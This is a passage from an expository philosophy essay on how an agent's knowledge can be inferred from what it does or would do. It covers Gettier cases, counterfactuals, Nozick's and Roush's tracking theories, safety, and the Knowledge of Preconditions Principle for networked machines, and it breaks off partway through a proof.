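# Inferring What an Agent Knows from What It Would Do

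## What is being claimed when we say that an agent knows something?

An observer who says that an agent knows something is making a knowledge attribution. Hannon's *Knowledge, Concept of* lists "know" among the ten most used English verbs and notes that every human language allegedly has a word with the same meaning. Observers often have little evidence except the agent's conduct: what it did, and what it would apparently have done had things been different. They judge dogs and chess programs this way, as they do colleagues. Philosophers, decision theorists and computer scientists have tried to turn this practice into a theory, and whether any of them succeeded depends on what it means to say that an agent knows something.

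A courier turns off the main road shortly before a bridge that is closed that day. She may have known about the closure because she had read a notice at the depot. But she may also have guessed, or she may turn there every morning out of habit, or she may simply like the other road better. The turn looks the same in all four cases, so a behavioural test of knowledge needs evidence beyond the turn to tell them apart.

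### Truth, belief and confidence

The courier may know that the bridge is closed. This is a proposition, something that can be true or false. If the bridge is closed, knowing whether it is open means knowing that it is closed.

Knowing how to do something seems different from knowing that something is true. The courier's riding directly displays her knowledge of how to ride a bicycle. On an old account of ability, an agent is able to do whatever she would succeed in doing if she tried, so an observer need only watch her try. But no single performance displays in the same way her knowledge that the bridge is closed. Some philosophers, including Jason Stanley, hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, and others disagree. The theories relevant to the courier's turn are about knowing that.

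An agent can know only what is true. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) points out that nobody knows that eighty-four is prime, because it isn't. Allan Hazlett disagrees because people use "know" more loosely than this. Spectators may say that they "knew" the home team would lose, even after it wins in the final seconds. Most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) consider such remarks exaggerations. Their rule has an odd consequence for anyone who infers knowledge from behavior. Suppose that the road crew reopened the bridge at dawn and nobody took down the notice. The courier reads it, believes it and turns off exactly as before, yet she doesn't know that the bridge is closed. Her thoughts and behavior are the same as when it was closed, but whether she knows also depends on the state of the bridge.

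To say that a courier knows a road is closed is also to say that she believes it, in a fairly strong sense of "believes". This is outright belief, which means she has settled the question. Credence is an agent's degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. A courier who thinks a closure is only somewhat likely may still take the detour to be safe. Her detour would then show that she has some credence in the closure, but not that she believes it outright.

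What people say is not a perfect guide to what they believe either. The encyclopedia describes Walter, who comes home to a burned-down house, says "I don't believe it", and then phones his insurance company. The call would be hard to explain if he had meant what he said. Colin Radford gave a harder example in 1966. Albert is quizzed on English history and thinks he is guessing when he answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, but he gets that and most of the other questions right. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Some critics reply that he believes it tacitly, others that he is too unsure to know it. In 2013, Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel found evidence that many ordinary speakers react as Radford did. Albert's mostly correct answers are behavioural evidence against his own report that he is guessing.

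### A justified true belief that falls short

A courier who correctly guesses that the bridge is closed, and feels certain of it, has a true belief. Most philosophers deny that she has knowledge, though some recognise a weak sense of the word in which true belief is enough. In John Hawthorne's example, a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. It seems natural to count every student who writes "Vienna", whatever their reasons.

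For the stronger sense, the textbook formula adds a third condition. An agent S knows a proposition P if and only if

1. P is true;
2. S believes P; and
3. S is justified in believing P.

Justification here means adequate support for the belief, and S need not be able to defend it. Most people have never defended their belief that five plus five is ten and wouldn't know where to start. Some animals may therefore be able to meet this requirement. Other theorists go further and require only that a reliable process produced the belief. Fred Dretske thought this version made better sense of what animals know.

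Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over from a belief to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he has never counted them. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good evidence for it. But he doesn't know it, because his evidence is about Jones and the conclusion is true because of facts about Smith.

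Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, although the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described one long before Gettier, around 770, in which a traveller sees a mirage at a spot where there really is water under a rock. Suppose the courier sees an electronic sign at the junction that reads "bridge closed". The sign jammed on that message a month ago, and the bridge has been open on most days since, but today it happens to be closed. The courier has no reason to distrust the sign, so her belief is justified and true, but she doesn't know that the bridge is closed. Bertrand Russell gave a similar example of someone who looks at a stopped clock at the moment when it happens to be right.

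An obvious repair is to require that the agent not infer her belief from anything false. Smith fails that requirement because he relied on the falsehood that Jones would get the job. But the requirement doesn't rule out every justified true belief that falls short of knowledge. Suppose James, on a park bench, sees what looks like a dog in a field. It is a robot, good enough to fool anyone at that distance, and a real dog is lying out of sight a few feet away. James's belief that there is a dog in the field is justified and true, and he arguably formed it just by looking, without inferring it from anything. Philosophers have proposed many other repairs since 1963, but none has won wide acceptance.

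Gettier cases are a problem for anyone observing an agent's behavior because the bad luck lies outside that behavior. The courier at the jammed sign turns where a courier at a working sign would turn, and if someone stopped her, she would give the same reasons with the same confidence. The two couriers differ only in what they would have done if the bridge had been open.

### How to evaluate "if the bridge had been open"

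A statement about what would have been the case had something been otherwise is a counterfactual. The most popular account among philosophers goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) sets it out along with its rivals. To evaluate "if the bridge had been open, she would have ridden straight on", go to the possible situations in which the bridge is open and which otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual one. Then see what she does there. If she rides straight on in all of them, the counterfactual is true. If she turns off in even one, it is false. In symbols, with A for the "if" clause and C for the rest:

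A > C is true when every closest situation in which A holds is one in which C holds.

Situations in which the bridge is open and she also has a parcel for a house by the river are less like the actual one, so they don't count. That is why adding a condition to the "if" clause can reverse the conclusion without contradiction. She would have ridden on if the bridge had been open, but would have turned off if it had been open and she had also had that parcel.

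The difficulty is deciding what counts as "closest". Suppose the sign works, and on the actual morning it reads "closed". If we imagine the bridge open but leave the sign as it was, we preserve one more actual fact. But she would then turn off before an open bridge, and nobody who relied on a sign could pass a test of this kind. Kit Fine raised the general problem in 1975. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a war. Yet a world in which he pressed it, a wire failed and history carried on peacefully looks far more like ours than a world in ruins.

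Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking what matters for closeness: first, avoiding large violations of the laws of nature; second, keeping the largest possible stretch of history exactly the same; third, avoiding small violations of law. Rough resemblance after the point of change counts for little or nothing. In the courier's case, we keep everything as it was until just before the crew closed the bridge, suppose that they leave it open, and let events run on. If the sign works, it then reads "open" and she rides straight on; if it is jammed, it still reads "closed" and she turns off. These are the results we want, but the ranking has trouble with other cases. Suppose someone declines to bet on heads, and the coin is then tossed and lands heads. "If you had bet, you would have won" sounds right, but it assumes that the later toss would have come out the same way, and the ranking gives no reason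 to assume that. Lewis admitted that he didn't know what to make of such cases.

A rival account does without similarity and uses a causal model, a list of variables with equations for what depends on what:

- sign := state of the bridge
- belief := what the sign reads
- turn := what she believes

We evaluate the counterfactual by setting the first variable to "open" by hand, ignoring whatever normally determines it, and recomputing the rest in order. If the sign works, both the sign and the turn change. If the sign is jammed, the first equation becomes "sign := closed", so neither changes. This method is tidier, but somebody has to supply the equations, and philosophers disagree about whether we can say what such equations mean without already relying on counterfactuals.

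Whether a counterfactual seems true also depends on context. In W. V. Quine's example, we could say that if Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether we have his ruthlessness or his weapons in mind. Two observers could agree on every fact about the courier and still disagree about what she would have done, because they hold different things fixed. Alan Hájek argues that most ordinary counterfactuals are strictly false, since there is nearly always some tiny chance of a different outcome. Many philosophers dispute this, but for an agent whose behaviour is partly random, "would very probably have" is often more defensible than "would have".

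Two of the best-known proposed conditions on knowledge, sensitivity and safety, are counterfactuals about belief. Sensitivity requires that the agent would not have believed the proposition if it had been false, and safety requires that her belief, formed as it was, could not easily have been false. Counterfactuals about action are easier to observe, and they help distinguish the four couriers. If the bridge had been open, the courier who read an accurate notice would have ridden on. The other three would still have turned off, including the guesser, because nothing about the bridge prompted her guess. If those three were told that the bridge had reopened, only the guesser would ride on. If the river road became unpleasant, the courier who liked it would stop taking it, while the one who turns out of habit would keep turning.

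But action depends on what an agent wants as well as on what she believes. A fifth courier who has read the accurate notice and also loves the river road would have turned off whether the bridge was open or closed. She knows that the bridge is closed, but her route doesn't depend on whether it is. Theories that work from choices therefore need to account for wants, usually with utility, a number for how much an agent values an outcome. They also need to describe what an agent would do in situations that never arise. A policy does this by specifying what the agent does in each situation it may meet. "Always turn off here" and "turn off here when there is a closure notice" are different policies, but both make the courier turn off when the notice is posted.

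### Evidence for knowledge and a definition of it

Everything so far could serve either of two projects, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. The first uses behaviour as evidence that an agent knows something. Behaviour E supports the attribution K when E is more probable if K is true than if it is false:

P(E | K) > P(E | not K)

The courier's turn is weak evidence by this standard, because it would be just as likely if the courier were following a habit or liked the river. Behaviour that these other explanations make unlikely is better evidence.

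Timothy Williamson has an example in which even true belief is one of the rivals to knowledge. A burglar ransacks a house all night looking for a diamond. If he had merely had a true belief that there was a diamond in the house, because someone had told him falsely that it was under the bed, he would probably have looked there, given up the belief and left. In the passage that McGlynn (2008) quotes, Williamson concludes that, given suitable background conditions, the all-night search is more probable if the burglar entered knowing that there was a diamond than if he entered with a true belief that fell short of knowledge. One reply is that the two burglars differ in their other beliefs, since only one of them believed there was a diamond solely because he thought it was under the bed, and that these beliefs explain the search without mentioning knowledge. I find that reply strong as a point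 about explanation.

 The inequality survives it, however, and an inequality between probabilities is all that the use of behaviour as evidence requires.

Defining knowledge by behaviour is a stronger claim than treating behaviour as evidence of knowledge. A definition has the form "S knows P if and only if J", and in a behavioural definition J is a statement about what S does or would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that such a definition has to hold in every possible case, not only in every actual one. Suppose that every courier who ever turned off at that junction knew of a closure. The turn would then be very strong evidence of knowledge, but it would still fail as a definition because a courier could turn off for the view. A single possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition, even if the behaviour remains good evidence despite many actual exceptions.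 What S would do is a better candidate for J than what S actually does, much as "it would break if it fell" is a better account of a fragile glass than "it broke", but a definition based on what S would do must also hold in every possible case.

Williamson, in *Knowledge and Belief*, doubts that knowledge can be defined as true belief plus something else. He compares it to crimson. Everything crimson is red, but nobody expects to define crimson as red plus some property other than being crimson, and he sees no reason why knowledge should be different. The comparison doesn't prove his point, though the many failed attempts to repair the definition since Gettier support it. Even if he is right, behaviour can still be evidence of knowledge, just as a colour chart can help someone pick out crimson.

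Definitions that everyone admits are false can also be useful. *Accomplishing Accomplishment* often uses the counterfactual account, on which an agent knows a proposition if she would not have believed it had it been false, while conceding that the account is wrong as a definition and needs to be handled with caution. The paper credits James Cargile with a subtler version, which is to give the defined notion its own name, "schmoledge", work out its properties, and then check which of them are acceptable for knowledge. Similarly, an engineer who leaves turbulence out of a model has to watch for the places where it matters.

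## Would the agent have believed otherwise if the proposition had been false?

If the bridge had been open, the courier at the working sign would have believed otherwise, and the courier at the jammed sign would not. Robert Nozick made that difference the core of a theory of knowledge in his book *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a shortened reprint of the chapter, gives four conditions. An agent S knows a proposition P if and only if

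1. P is true;
2. S believes P;
3. if P were false, S would not believe P; and
4. if P were true, S would believe P.

Condition 3 is sensitivity, and philosophers now usually call condition 4 adherence. Nozick says that a belief that meets both "tracks" the truth, and he does not include justification among his conditions.

### From causes to counterfactuals

Tracking theories grew out of a causal theory. In 1967 Alvin Goldman proposed that S knows P when an unbroken causal chain runs from the fact to S's belief. Adams (2005), in *Tracking Theories of Knowledge*, describes a problem case in which a reporter sees that P is true, a misprint reverses the story, and a hurried reader misreads the misprint and so believes P. The chain is unbroken, but the reader's belief is true only because two mistakes cancelled out. Goldman therefore added that S must be able to reconstruct the important links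 in the chain.

Fred Dretske described a case in 1971 that meets this requirement too. Harold has a ticket in a lottery for a Porsche, and a rich friend has decided to buy him one if he loses. You know all this, see Harold driving a new Porsche, and conclude correctly that the friend bought it. You have the causal chain right, but you don't know where the car came from, because you never heard how the lottery came out and would have believed the same thing if Harold had won it.

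Dretske's theory required a conclusive reason, one that S would not have had unless P were true. What counts as conclusive depends on the circumstances. Suppose Judy has an identical twin, Trudy, and you can't tell them apart. Judy's familiar face is a conclusive reason to believe that Judy is in front of you if Trudy lives in Irkutsk and would never leave, but not if Trudy often visits. Dretske's counterfactual connects S's evidence to the fact, while Nozick's connects S's belief to it. Nozick worked out his theory independently and credits Dretske in a note, after friends who had read a draft pointed out the resemblance.

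Sensitivity gives plausible results in many cases where a justified true belief falls short of knowledge. If no real dog had been lying out of sight, James would still have taken the robot for a dog. Nozick also discusses Henry, who sees a real barn from his car in a region that, unknown to him, is full of papier-mâché copies. If the thing in the field had not been a barn, it might have been a copy, and Henry would still have believed it was a barn, so he doesn't know that it is one. If the copies were all in another country, they would make no difference, because none of them would have been standing in the field instead.

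For a true belief that P to meet Nozick's adherence condition, S must also believe P in the other nearby situations in which P is true. If the condition covered only the closest situation in which P is true, it would be redundant, because that is the actual situation, where S already believes P. Nozick needs the condition to deny knowledge to a man who floats in a tank while psychologists stimulate his brain, and who believes that he is in a tank because they have given him that belief. The belief is sensitive, since he would not have had it outside the tank. But it fails adherence, because the psychologists could as easily have given him some other belief while he floated there.

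Nozick also applies adherence to a case of Gilbert Harman's. Newspapers correctly report that a dictator has been killed, and all the country's media then falsely deny it. One man reads the report but misses the denials. Nozick says the man doesn't know the dictator is dead, because he would have believed the denials if he had seen them, as everyone else did. This result is more debatable, because it makes the man's knowledge depend on denials he never saw.

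### Why the method has to stay the same

A grandmother sees her grandson on a visit and believes that he is well. If he had been ill or dead, the family would have told her that he was well, to spare her distress, and she would have believed them. Her belief therefore fails condition 3 as it stands, even though she can see that he is healthy.

Nozick responded by adding the method M by which S formed the belief:

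3. if P were false and S used M to settle whether P, S would not believe P by way of M; and
4. if P were true and S used M to settle whether P, S would believe P by way of M.

The grandmother's method is looking at her grandson. If he had been ill and she had looked, she would have noticed. What the family would have told her no longer matters, because believing them is a different method. Adherence needs the same restriction. Adams and Clarke, in *Toward Saving Nozick from Kripke*, point out that without the restriction only God could satisfy adherence, since everyone else would miss some truths by looking in the wrong place.

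An observer who wants to know what the grandmother knows therefore has to find out how she formed her belief as well as what she would have believed, and he has to decide how finely to describe her method. "Using her eyes", "looking at his face from across the table" and "looking at his face in good light when he is smiling" can all describe the same episode, but the result of the test can depend on which description he uses.

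### Zebras and disguised mules

Dretske's best-known example, from 1970, is a visit to a zoo. You see striped animals in the zebra pen and believe that they are zebras. If they hadn't been zebras, the pen would have held some other animal, perhaps an antelope, and you would have noticed. So your belief is sensitive. You also believe that the animals are not mules cleverly disguised as zebras, which you realise follows from their being zebras. But if they had been disguised mules, you would still have believed that they weren't, so this belief is not sensitive.

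Sensitivity therefore conflicts with closure, the principle that if S knows P, and knows that P implies Q, then S knows Q. A more careful version also requires S to draw the inference. Dretske accepted the conflict. In the passage quoted in *Nozick and world tracking*, he agrees with the sceptic that you don't know the animals aren't disguised mules, but denies that this stops you from knowing that they are zebras.

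Nozick's general explanation is that when P implies Q but not the reverse, it usually takes a smaller change to make P false than to make Q false, because P is the stronger claim. In his example, he is sitting in Jerusalem. P is that he is awake on a chair there, and Q is that he is not in a tank near Alpha Centauri being stimulated to believe P. If P were false, he would be standing up or asleep nearby and would not believe P, but if Q were false, he would be in the tank and would still believe Q. These are very different situations, so the fact that he would not believe P in the first does not guarantee that he would not believe Q in the second.

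Nozick sees this as an advantage of the theory. A sceptic argues that you don't know you are not in the tank, and concludes that you don't know you are reading. Nozick agrees with the first claim, and thinks the sceptic relies on something like sensitivity to support it, since you would believe the same thing if you were in the tank. But the sceptic needs closure to get from the first claim to the second, and closure fails if knowledge requires belief to vary with the facts in this way.

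Many philosophers would rather give up sensitivity than closure, because deduction is one of the main ways people extend their knowledge. Nozick still allowed some knowledge by deduction. On his view, as Becker and Black report in *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology*, knowledge passes from a premise to a conclusion when the belief in the premise also tracks the truth of the conclusion. If the animals were disguised mules, you would still believe that they were zebras, so you can't come to know that they aren't mules by deducing it from your belief that they're zebras. This seems right about the zoo, since it would be odd to rule out a clever disguise just by reasoning from how the animals look.

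### A red barn that is not known to be a barn

Saul Kripke found a case in which the failure of closure is much harder to accept. Peg is in a region where people can fake barns of any colour except red. She looks at a real red barn in good light. If there had been no red barn there, she would not have believed there was one. But if there had been no barn at all, there might have been a white fake, and she would have believed it was a barn. So it seems that, on Nozick's conditions, Peg knows there is a red barn in front of her but doesn't know there is a barn.

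This can't be excused as a concession to the sceptic, because Peg is only dropping the word "red", not reasoning her way out of an elaborate deception. Nozick himself noticed that his theory lets someone know "P and Q" without knowing Q, and Wolff (1998), in *Philosophical Explanations*, writes that many critics consider this enough to refute the theory.

Adams and Clarke reply that Kripke switches methods partway through his argument. Peg formed both beliefs from the look of a red barn. A white fake barn might have fooled her, but she would then have been relying on a different look. They deny that a "red-barn method" is a philosopher's invention, since sticklebacks detect their rivals' red markings in the mating season.

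Their reply depends on where the method appears in the condition. They argue that if there had been no red barn and Peg had believed there was a barn, she would not have been using the red-barn look. But a condition that requires only this is too easy to meet. Suppose a fortune-teller sets up at the courier's junction only when the closed bridge is holding up traffic, and he tells every customer that the bridge is closed. If the bridge had been open, a courier who believes him would not have got that belief from him, because he would not have been there. Yet she hardly knows that the bridge is closed. Nozick's wording excludes her, because under it we have to suppose that she consults him with the bridge open, and then she would have believed him wrongly. If we apply the same wording to the red-barn look, we have to suppose that Peg has that look before her and no barn is there, so she would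 be wrong about the red barn as well. The narrow method therefore either counts the fortune-teller's customer as knowing or denies Peg the knowledge she was supposed to have.

Conjunctions also cause a problem that defining the method more narrowly doesn't solve. In an example from Weatherson (2006), in *Tracking the Evidence*, a poker player believes that there are more flies than pandas, but only because she wrongly thinks pandas are extinct. She can also see which five cards she holds, so she believes the conjunction "there are more flies than pandas, and I hold these five cards". The easiest way for the conjunction to be false is for her to have been dealt different cards, and then she would not have believed it. The conjunction therefore passes Nozick's test, even though her belief in the first half rests on a mistake about pandas and she uses the same methods throughout.

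### Rubbish chutes and sums

Ernest Sosa objected in 1999 that sensitivity excludes ordinary inductive knowledge, which goes beyond what the agent has observed. A woman drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in her building and a moment later believes that it is in the basement. She seems to know this. But if the bag had not been in the basement, it would have caught on something on the way down, and she would still have believed that it was in the basement. Jonathan Vogel had used a similar example in 1987.

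On Lewis's ranking, we should keep history the same for as long as possible, so the closest situation in which the bag isn't in the basement is one in which she drops it and it snags. A defender therefore can't use this ranking to say that the closest situation is one in which she never dropped it. A better reply is to accept that she doesn't know, and to compare her with someone who holds one ticket in a fair lottery. Most people would deny that he knows before the draw that his ticket will lose, however long the odds. Sensitivity explains why, because he would still believe that it would lose if it were going to win. Bags may catch in chutes more often than tickets win lotteries, so a critic has to explain why the woman knows and the ticket holder doesn't. That is a fair challenge, but anyone who makes it must also accept that a courier who read an accurate notice at eight would no longer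 know at nine that the bridge is still closed, unless word of an early reopening would have reached her.

Necessary truths cause a different problem, because there is no possible situation in which seven plus five is not twelve. On the closest-situation account, a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause is automatically true. Everyone who believes the sum therefore meets the sensitivity condition, including someone who picked the answer from a hat.

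Nozick's solution was to drop sensitivity for necessary truths and rely on adherence. Adherence excludes the person with the hat, who could easily have drawn another number and not believed that the answer was twelve. It doesn't exclude someone who holds a mathematical truth as an unshakable dogma and would have believed it in any nearby situation. A more promising approach is to look at other questions of the same kind. Someone who works out seven plus five also gets eight plus five right, and the dogmatist may not. Researchers who want to say what a primality-testing program knows face the same difficulty, because a prime number could not have been composite.

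### Safety

Sosa proposed to turn the counterfactual around. Instead of asking what S would have believed if P had been false, he asked whether P would have been true if S had believed it:

- sensitivity: not P > S does not believe P
- safety: S believes P > P

These two forms are equivalent for the ordinary "if" of logic, but not for counterfactuals. Sensitivity depends on what S believes in the closest situations in which P is false, however far away they are. Safety requires only that P be true in all the nearby situations in which S believes it. As with adherence, these must include situations other than the actual one, or every true belief would be safe. Williamson defends a related requirement, that an agent who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Duncan Pritchard's version considers nearby situations in which the agent forms the belief in the same way as she actually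 did.

Under the safety condition, you can keep both beliefs about the zoo animals. If the zoo would never paint mules, no nearby situation contains painted mules, so you can know that the animals aren't disguised. The belief about the bag in the chute is also safe, provided that nothing nearly caught the bag. The courier's belief at the jammed sign is unsafe, because the bridge has been open on most days and could easily have been open today.

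But safety needs an account of "easily". A losing lottery ticket could have won if a few balls had fallen differently, which was very improbable but looks like a small change. If that makes the ticket holder's belief unsafe, then a slightly different twist of the bag may make the woman's belief unsafe as well. If we ignore both possibilities because they are improbable, the ticket holder knows that he will lose. Defenders of safety usually measure closeness by similarity rather than probability, and they have to argue that a snag in a well-made chute is less similar to what actually happened than a winning draw is. Sums are also a problem, because a belief in a necessary truth can't be false in any situation. Pritchard's later versions of safety therefore also consider the other beliefs that the agent might have formed on the same basis.

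In 2005 Juan Comesaña argued that a person can know something even if his belief is unsafe. Andy is giving a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, and he has hired Judy to stand at a crossroads and direct guests down the left road. He doesn't want Michael to come. If Judy sees Michael, she should send him down the left road like everyone else and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. One guest considers dressing as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. He asks Judy the way, and she tells him, correctly, that the party is down the left road. He seems to know where the party is. But he could easily have worn the costume, and then he would have had the same belief and been wrong.

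One reply is that the guest doesn't know, because he was so nearly misled. Another is that asking Judy while dressed as Michael is a different method of forming the belief. That would make his actual belief safe, but in both situations he asks Judy and believes her. Only Judy's instructions connect the costume to the party's location, and he has never heard of them. If we include such hidden facts in the method, we can count almost any true belief as safe, so how to describe a method matters as much for safety as for sensitivity. The case probably counts against sensitivity too, because if the party had been elsewhere, the most likely reason is that he had come as Michael.

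### Tracking with probabilities

Sherrilyn Roush, in her book *Tracking Truth* (2005), kept Nozick's idea but replaced the counterfactuals with conditional probabilities. Write b for "S believes P". S knows P by tracking when P is true, S believes it, and

- P(b | P) > 0.95
- P(not b | not P) > 0.95

Sankey (2007) notes in *Sherrilyn Roush* that Roush, like Nozick, doesn't require justification for knowledge. Arló-Costa (2006) sets out the rest of the theory in *Tracking Truth*, a review of Roush's book. On Roush's definition, S believes P if S would put at least 19 times as much money on P as on not-P when dividing it between bets that pay equally. For a consistent bettor, this corresponds to a credence of at least 0.95. Treating the probabilities in the two tracking conditions as S's own would lead to paradox, so Arló-Costa reads them as those of the observer who attributes the knowledge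 to S.

To restore closure, Roush adds that S also knows whatever follows from things S knows, provided S knows that it follows and believes it. Peg then knows there is a barn because she can deduce it from there being a red barn. Arló-Costa argues that the addition doesn't always work. In experiments, people reliably judge it more probable that a woman called Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, and they bet accordingly. Such a person may believe the conjunction by the 19-to-1 test without believing that Linda is a bank teller, and so can't know that she is one. Roush could restrict the theory to people who bet consistently, but then they would automatically know every logical truth, which she doesn't want either.

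Weatherson thinks that closure makes knowledge too easy. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, and an observer has closely followed the lives of the ticket holders. She tracks that the holder of ticket 1 won't be able to afford a $200,000 trip into space this year, because the most likely way he could afford it is by getting a job on Wall Street, and she would have heard about that. She also tracks that he could afford the trip if he won the $10 million prize, because he has given up gambling. From these she deduces that he will lose. If she is equally well informed about the other 98 losers, she can deduce before the draw that ticket 100 will win, which nobody can know. Weatherson grants that many other theories have trouble with such cases, and suggests that tracking might work better if it applied only to what an agent perceives.

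Roush's conditions also allow a more ordinary kind of error. A detector sounds on 95% of the nights when there is an intruder in a building, and on 2% of the nights when there isn't. Intruders come on 1% of nights. The guard believes that there is an intruder whenever the detector sounds, and never otherwise. Over 10,000 nights,

- 100 nights have an intruder, and the detector sounds on 95 of them;
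- 9,900 nights have none, and the detector sounds on 198 of them;
- so 95 of the 293 alarms are right, or about 32%.

Roush requires a hit rate above 95%, so a rate of exactly 95% is just too low. If we raise it to 96%, the guard meets both conditions. On a night with a real intruder, he therefore knows that there is one, by Roush's definition, although about 67% of the beliefs he forms from the alarm are false.

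The tracking conditions measure how the belief responds to the facts, rather than how often the belief is true when the agent holds it. For the guard, P(not b | not P) is 0.98, but P(P | b) is only about 0.33. If one bag in a thousand catches in the chute and the woman always believes that hers has arrived, P(P | b) is 0.999, but P(not b | not P) is zero. P(not b | not P) is roughly a probabilistic version of sensitivity, and P(P | b) of safety, so the two examples show that either can be high while the other is low.

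Roush can appeal to her separate theory of evidence, which compares the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true with its probability if the hypothesis is false. An alarm is 48 times as probable with an intruder as without one, so it is excellent evidence. But strong evidence for something rare can still leave it improbable, and the strength of the evidence doesn't explain why the guard should count as knowing. She can also appeal to her definition of belief. A guard who knew the figures would not bet 19 to 1 on an intruder, so by that definition he would not believe there was one. This is a good answer for well-informed guards, but a guard who has never heard of the base rate would make that bet, and the definition doesn't exclude him.

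A higher threshold would not solve the problem in general either. With intruders this rare, 95% of the alarms would be right only if the detector gave a false alarm on no more than about one quiet night in 2,000. If intruders were ten times rarer, the limit would be about one in 20,000. Roush could require directly that P(P | b) be high, but she would then be adding a form of safety to her theory. I think the change is worth making for anyone who wants to use an agent's record as evidence of knowledge, because such an observer usually sees the alarms and has to judge how many to trust.

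Using probabilities doesn't make necessary truths any easier to handle. A sum that can't be false has probability 1, so its negation has probability 0, and calculating P(not b | not P) requires dividing by zero. Arló-Costa points out that more general theories of probability allow conditions with probability 0, but someone still has to say what S would believe if the sum were false.

### From belief to action

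Betting is a kind of action, so Roush's theory already defines belief partly by what an agent would do. An observer might go further, leave belief out, and apply the tracking conditions to some action A:

- if P were false, S would not do A; and
- if P were true, S would do A.

This test has a practical advantage, since the observer can watch an action directly. But an agent can know P and fail the test, as the courier who loves the river road does. We can try to repair the test as Nozick did for the grandmother, by holding more things fixed. If we suppose that the courier wants only the quickest route, her turn depends on the closure again, but the observer then has to know her preferences before he can infer what she knows.

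An agent can also pass the test without knowing P, or even believing it. A new courier who follows an experienced colleague turns off when the bridge is closed and rides on when it is open, but may never have thought about the bridge. Similarly, a guard who knows the detector's figures might go to look every time it sounds, because a one-in-three chance of an intruder justifies a short walk. His walks track intruders as well as the detector does, at 96% and 98%, but he doesn't believe that anyone is there when he sets out.

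Finally, a turn off the main road, unlike a belief, doesn't have a proposition as its content. As long as the sign works, the courier's turn tracks the closure of the bridge and the wording of the sign equally well. An observer could try to separate the two by switching the sign to "closed" on a morning when the bridge is open. The courier would turn off, but that wouldn't show that she lacks beliefs about the bridge, because any courier who normally learns about the bridge by reading the sign would do the same.

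## If an action requires a condition to hold, must the agent know that it holds?

A bank wants its cash machines to pay only customers who have enough money in their accounts. One machine loses its connection to the rest of the bank and refuses a modest withdrawal to a customer with a large balance. Paying her would have been fine, but the machine couldn't distinguish her from a customer with an empty account, and a machine that pays in that situation will sooner or later pay someone it shouldn't. Although the bank's rule mentions only balances, a machine apparently can't follow it without knowing something about the customer's balance.

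In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) turned this reasoning into a theorem called the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle. If a condition must hold whenever an agent takes a certain action, then the agent must know that the condition holds when it takes that action. An observer who is sure of the requirement could then infer knowledge from the action alone, without working out what the agent wants. The proof is only a few lines long, but it relies on a technical sense of "know" that computer scientists developed for networks of machines.

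### Runs, local states and knowledge

Designers of such networks often talk about knowledge. For example, they may argue that once the sender of a data packet receives an acknowledgement, the sender knows that the packet has arrived and can discard its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, defined knowledge in a way that makes such remarks precise.

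A run is one complete possible history of a system, and a model of the system is a set of runs. The model normally contains every run that could occur if the agents followed their programs, given assumptions about things like how long messages take. At each moment of a run, an agent has a local state, which is all the information inside it that its next action can depend on. For a simple machine, this might be the contents of its memory. The local state does not include messages still on their way to the agent.

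Two moments, in the same run or in different runs, are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same at both. The definition is then:

An agent knows a proposition at a given moment if and only if the proposition is true at every moment in the model that the agent can't distinguish from that one.

The given moment is one of the moments the agent can't distinguish from it, so an agent can know only what is true. The definition has no separate conditions for belief or justification. It is a little like safety, but safety considers only nearby situations. Here a single indistinguishable moment at which the proposition is false rules out knowledge, however improbable that moment is.

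Halpern and Moses also allow other choices of what the agent can distinguish. A designer could base this on the agent's entire history instead of its present state, so that the agent never forgets anything. This is useful for proving that a task is impossible, because an agent that can't do the task with everything it has observed can't do it with less information.

### The largest number in a network

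In another of Moses's examples, four agents are connected in a line, and each starts with a number. Agent 1 must print the largest of the four numbers and nothing else. It starts with 75 and receives a message from Agent 2 that reads "my value is 100". 100 happens to be the largest number, so Agent 1 would be right to print it.

Now suppose a second run differs only in that Agent 3 starts with 150. If Agent 1 can receive the same message from Agent 2 in this run, its local state is the same in both runs, but printing 100 would be a mistake in the second. So even in the first run, where 100 is the largest number, Agent 1 doesn't know that it is.

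Whether it knows depends on what else can happen in the model:

- Suppose the numbers travel along the line from Agent 4, and each agent passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has received. Then a message of "100" from Agent 2 covers Agents 3 and 4 as well, and Agent 1 knows the answer after seeing only one number besides its own.
- If no agent can start with a number above 100, Agent 1 knows the answer as soon as it sees 100.
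- Suppose all the agents start together, messages take one tick of a clock, and agents forward a number only if it is larger than any they have already sent. Agent 1 also has the information that nobody is more than three steps away. It receives 100 at time 1. If it has received nothing else by time 3, it knows that 100 is the largest number, because a larger one would have arrived by then.
- If there might be a fifth agent, Agent 1 can receive all four numbers and still not know.

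### The proof

The principle needs two assumptions.

1. The agent's local state fixes whether it performs the action. If its local state is the same at two moments, it performs the action at both or at neither. Moses calls this a "conscious" action, although it doesn't require any awareness.
2. The condition holds at every moment in the model at which the agent performs the action. Moses calls this a necessary condition for the action.

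Suppose, for contradiction, that the agent performs the action at some moment without knowing that the condition holds.

- By the definition of knowledge, there is another moment in the model at which the agent's local state is the same and the condition is false.
- By assumption 1, the agent performs the action at that moment too.
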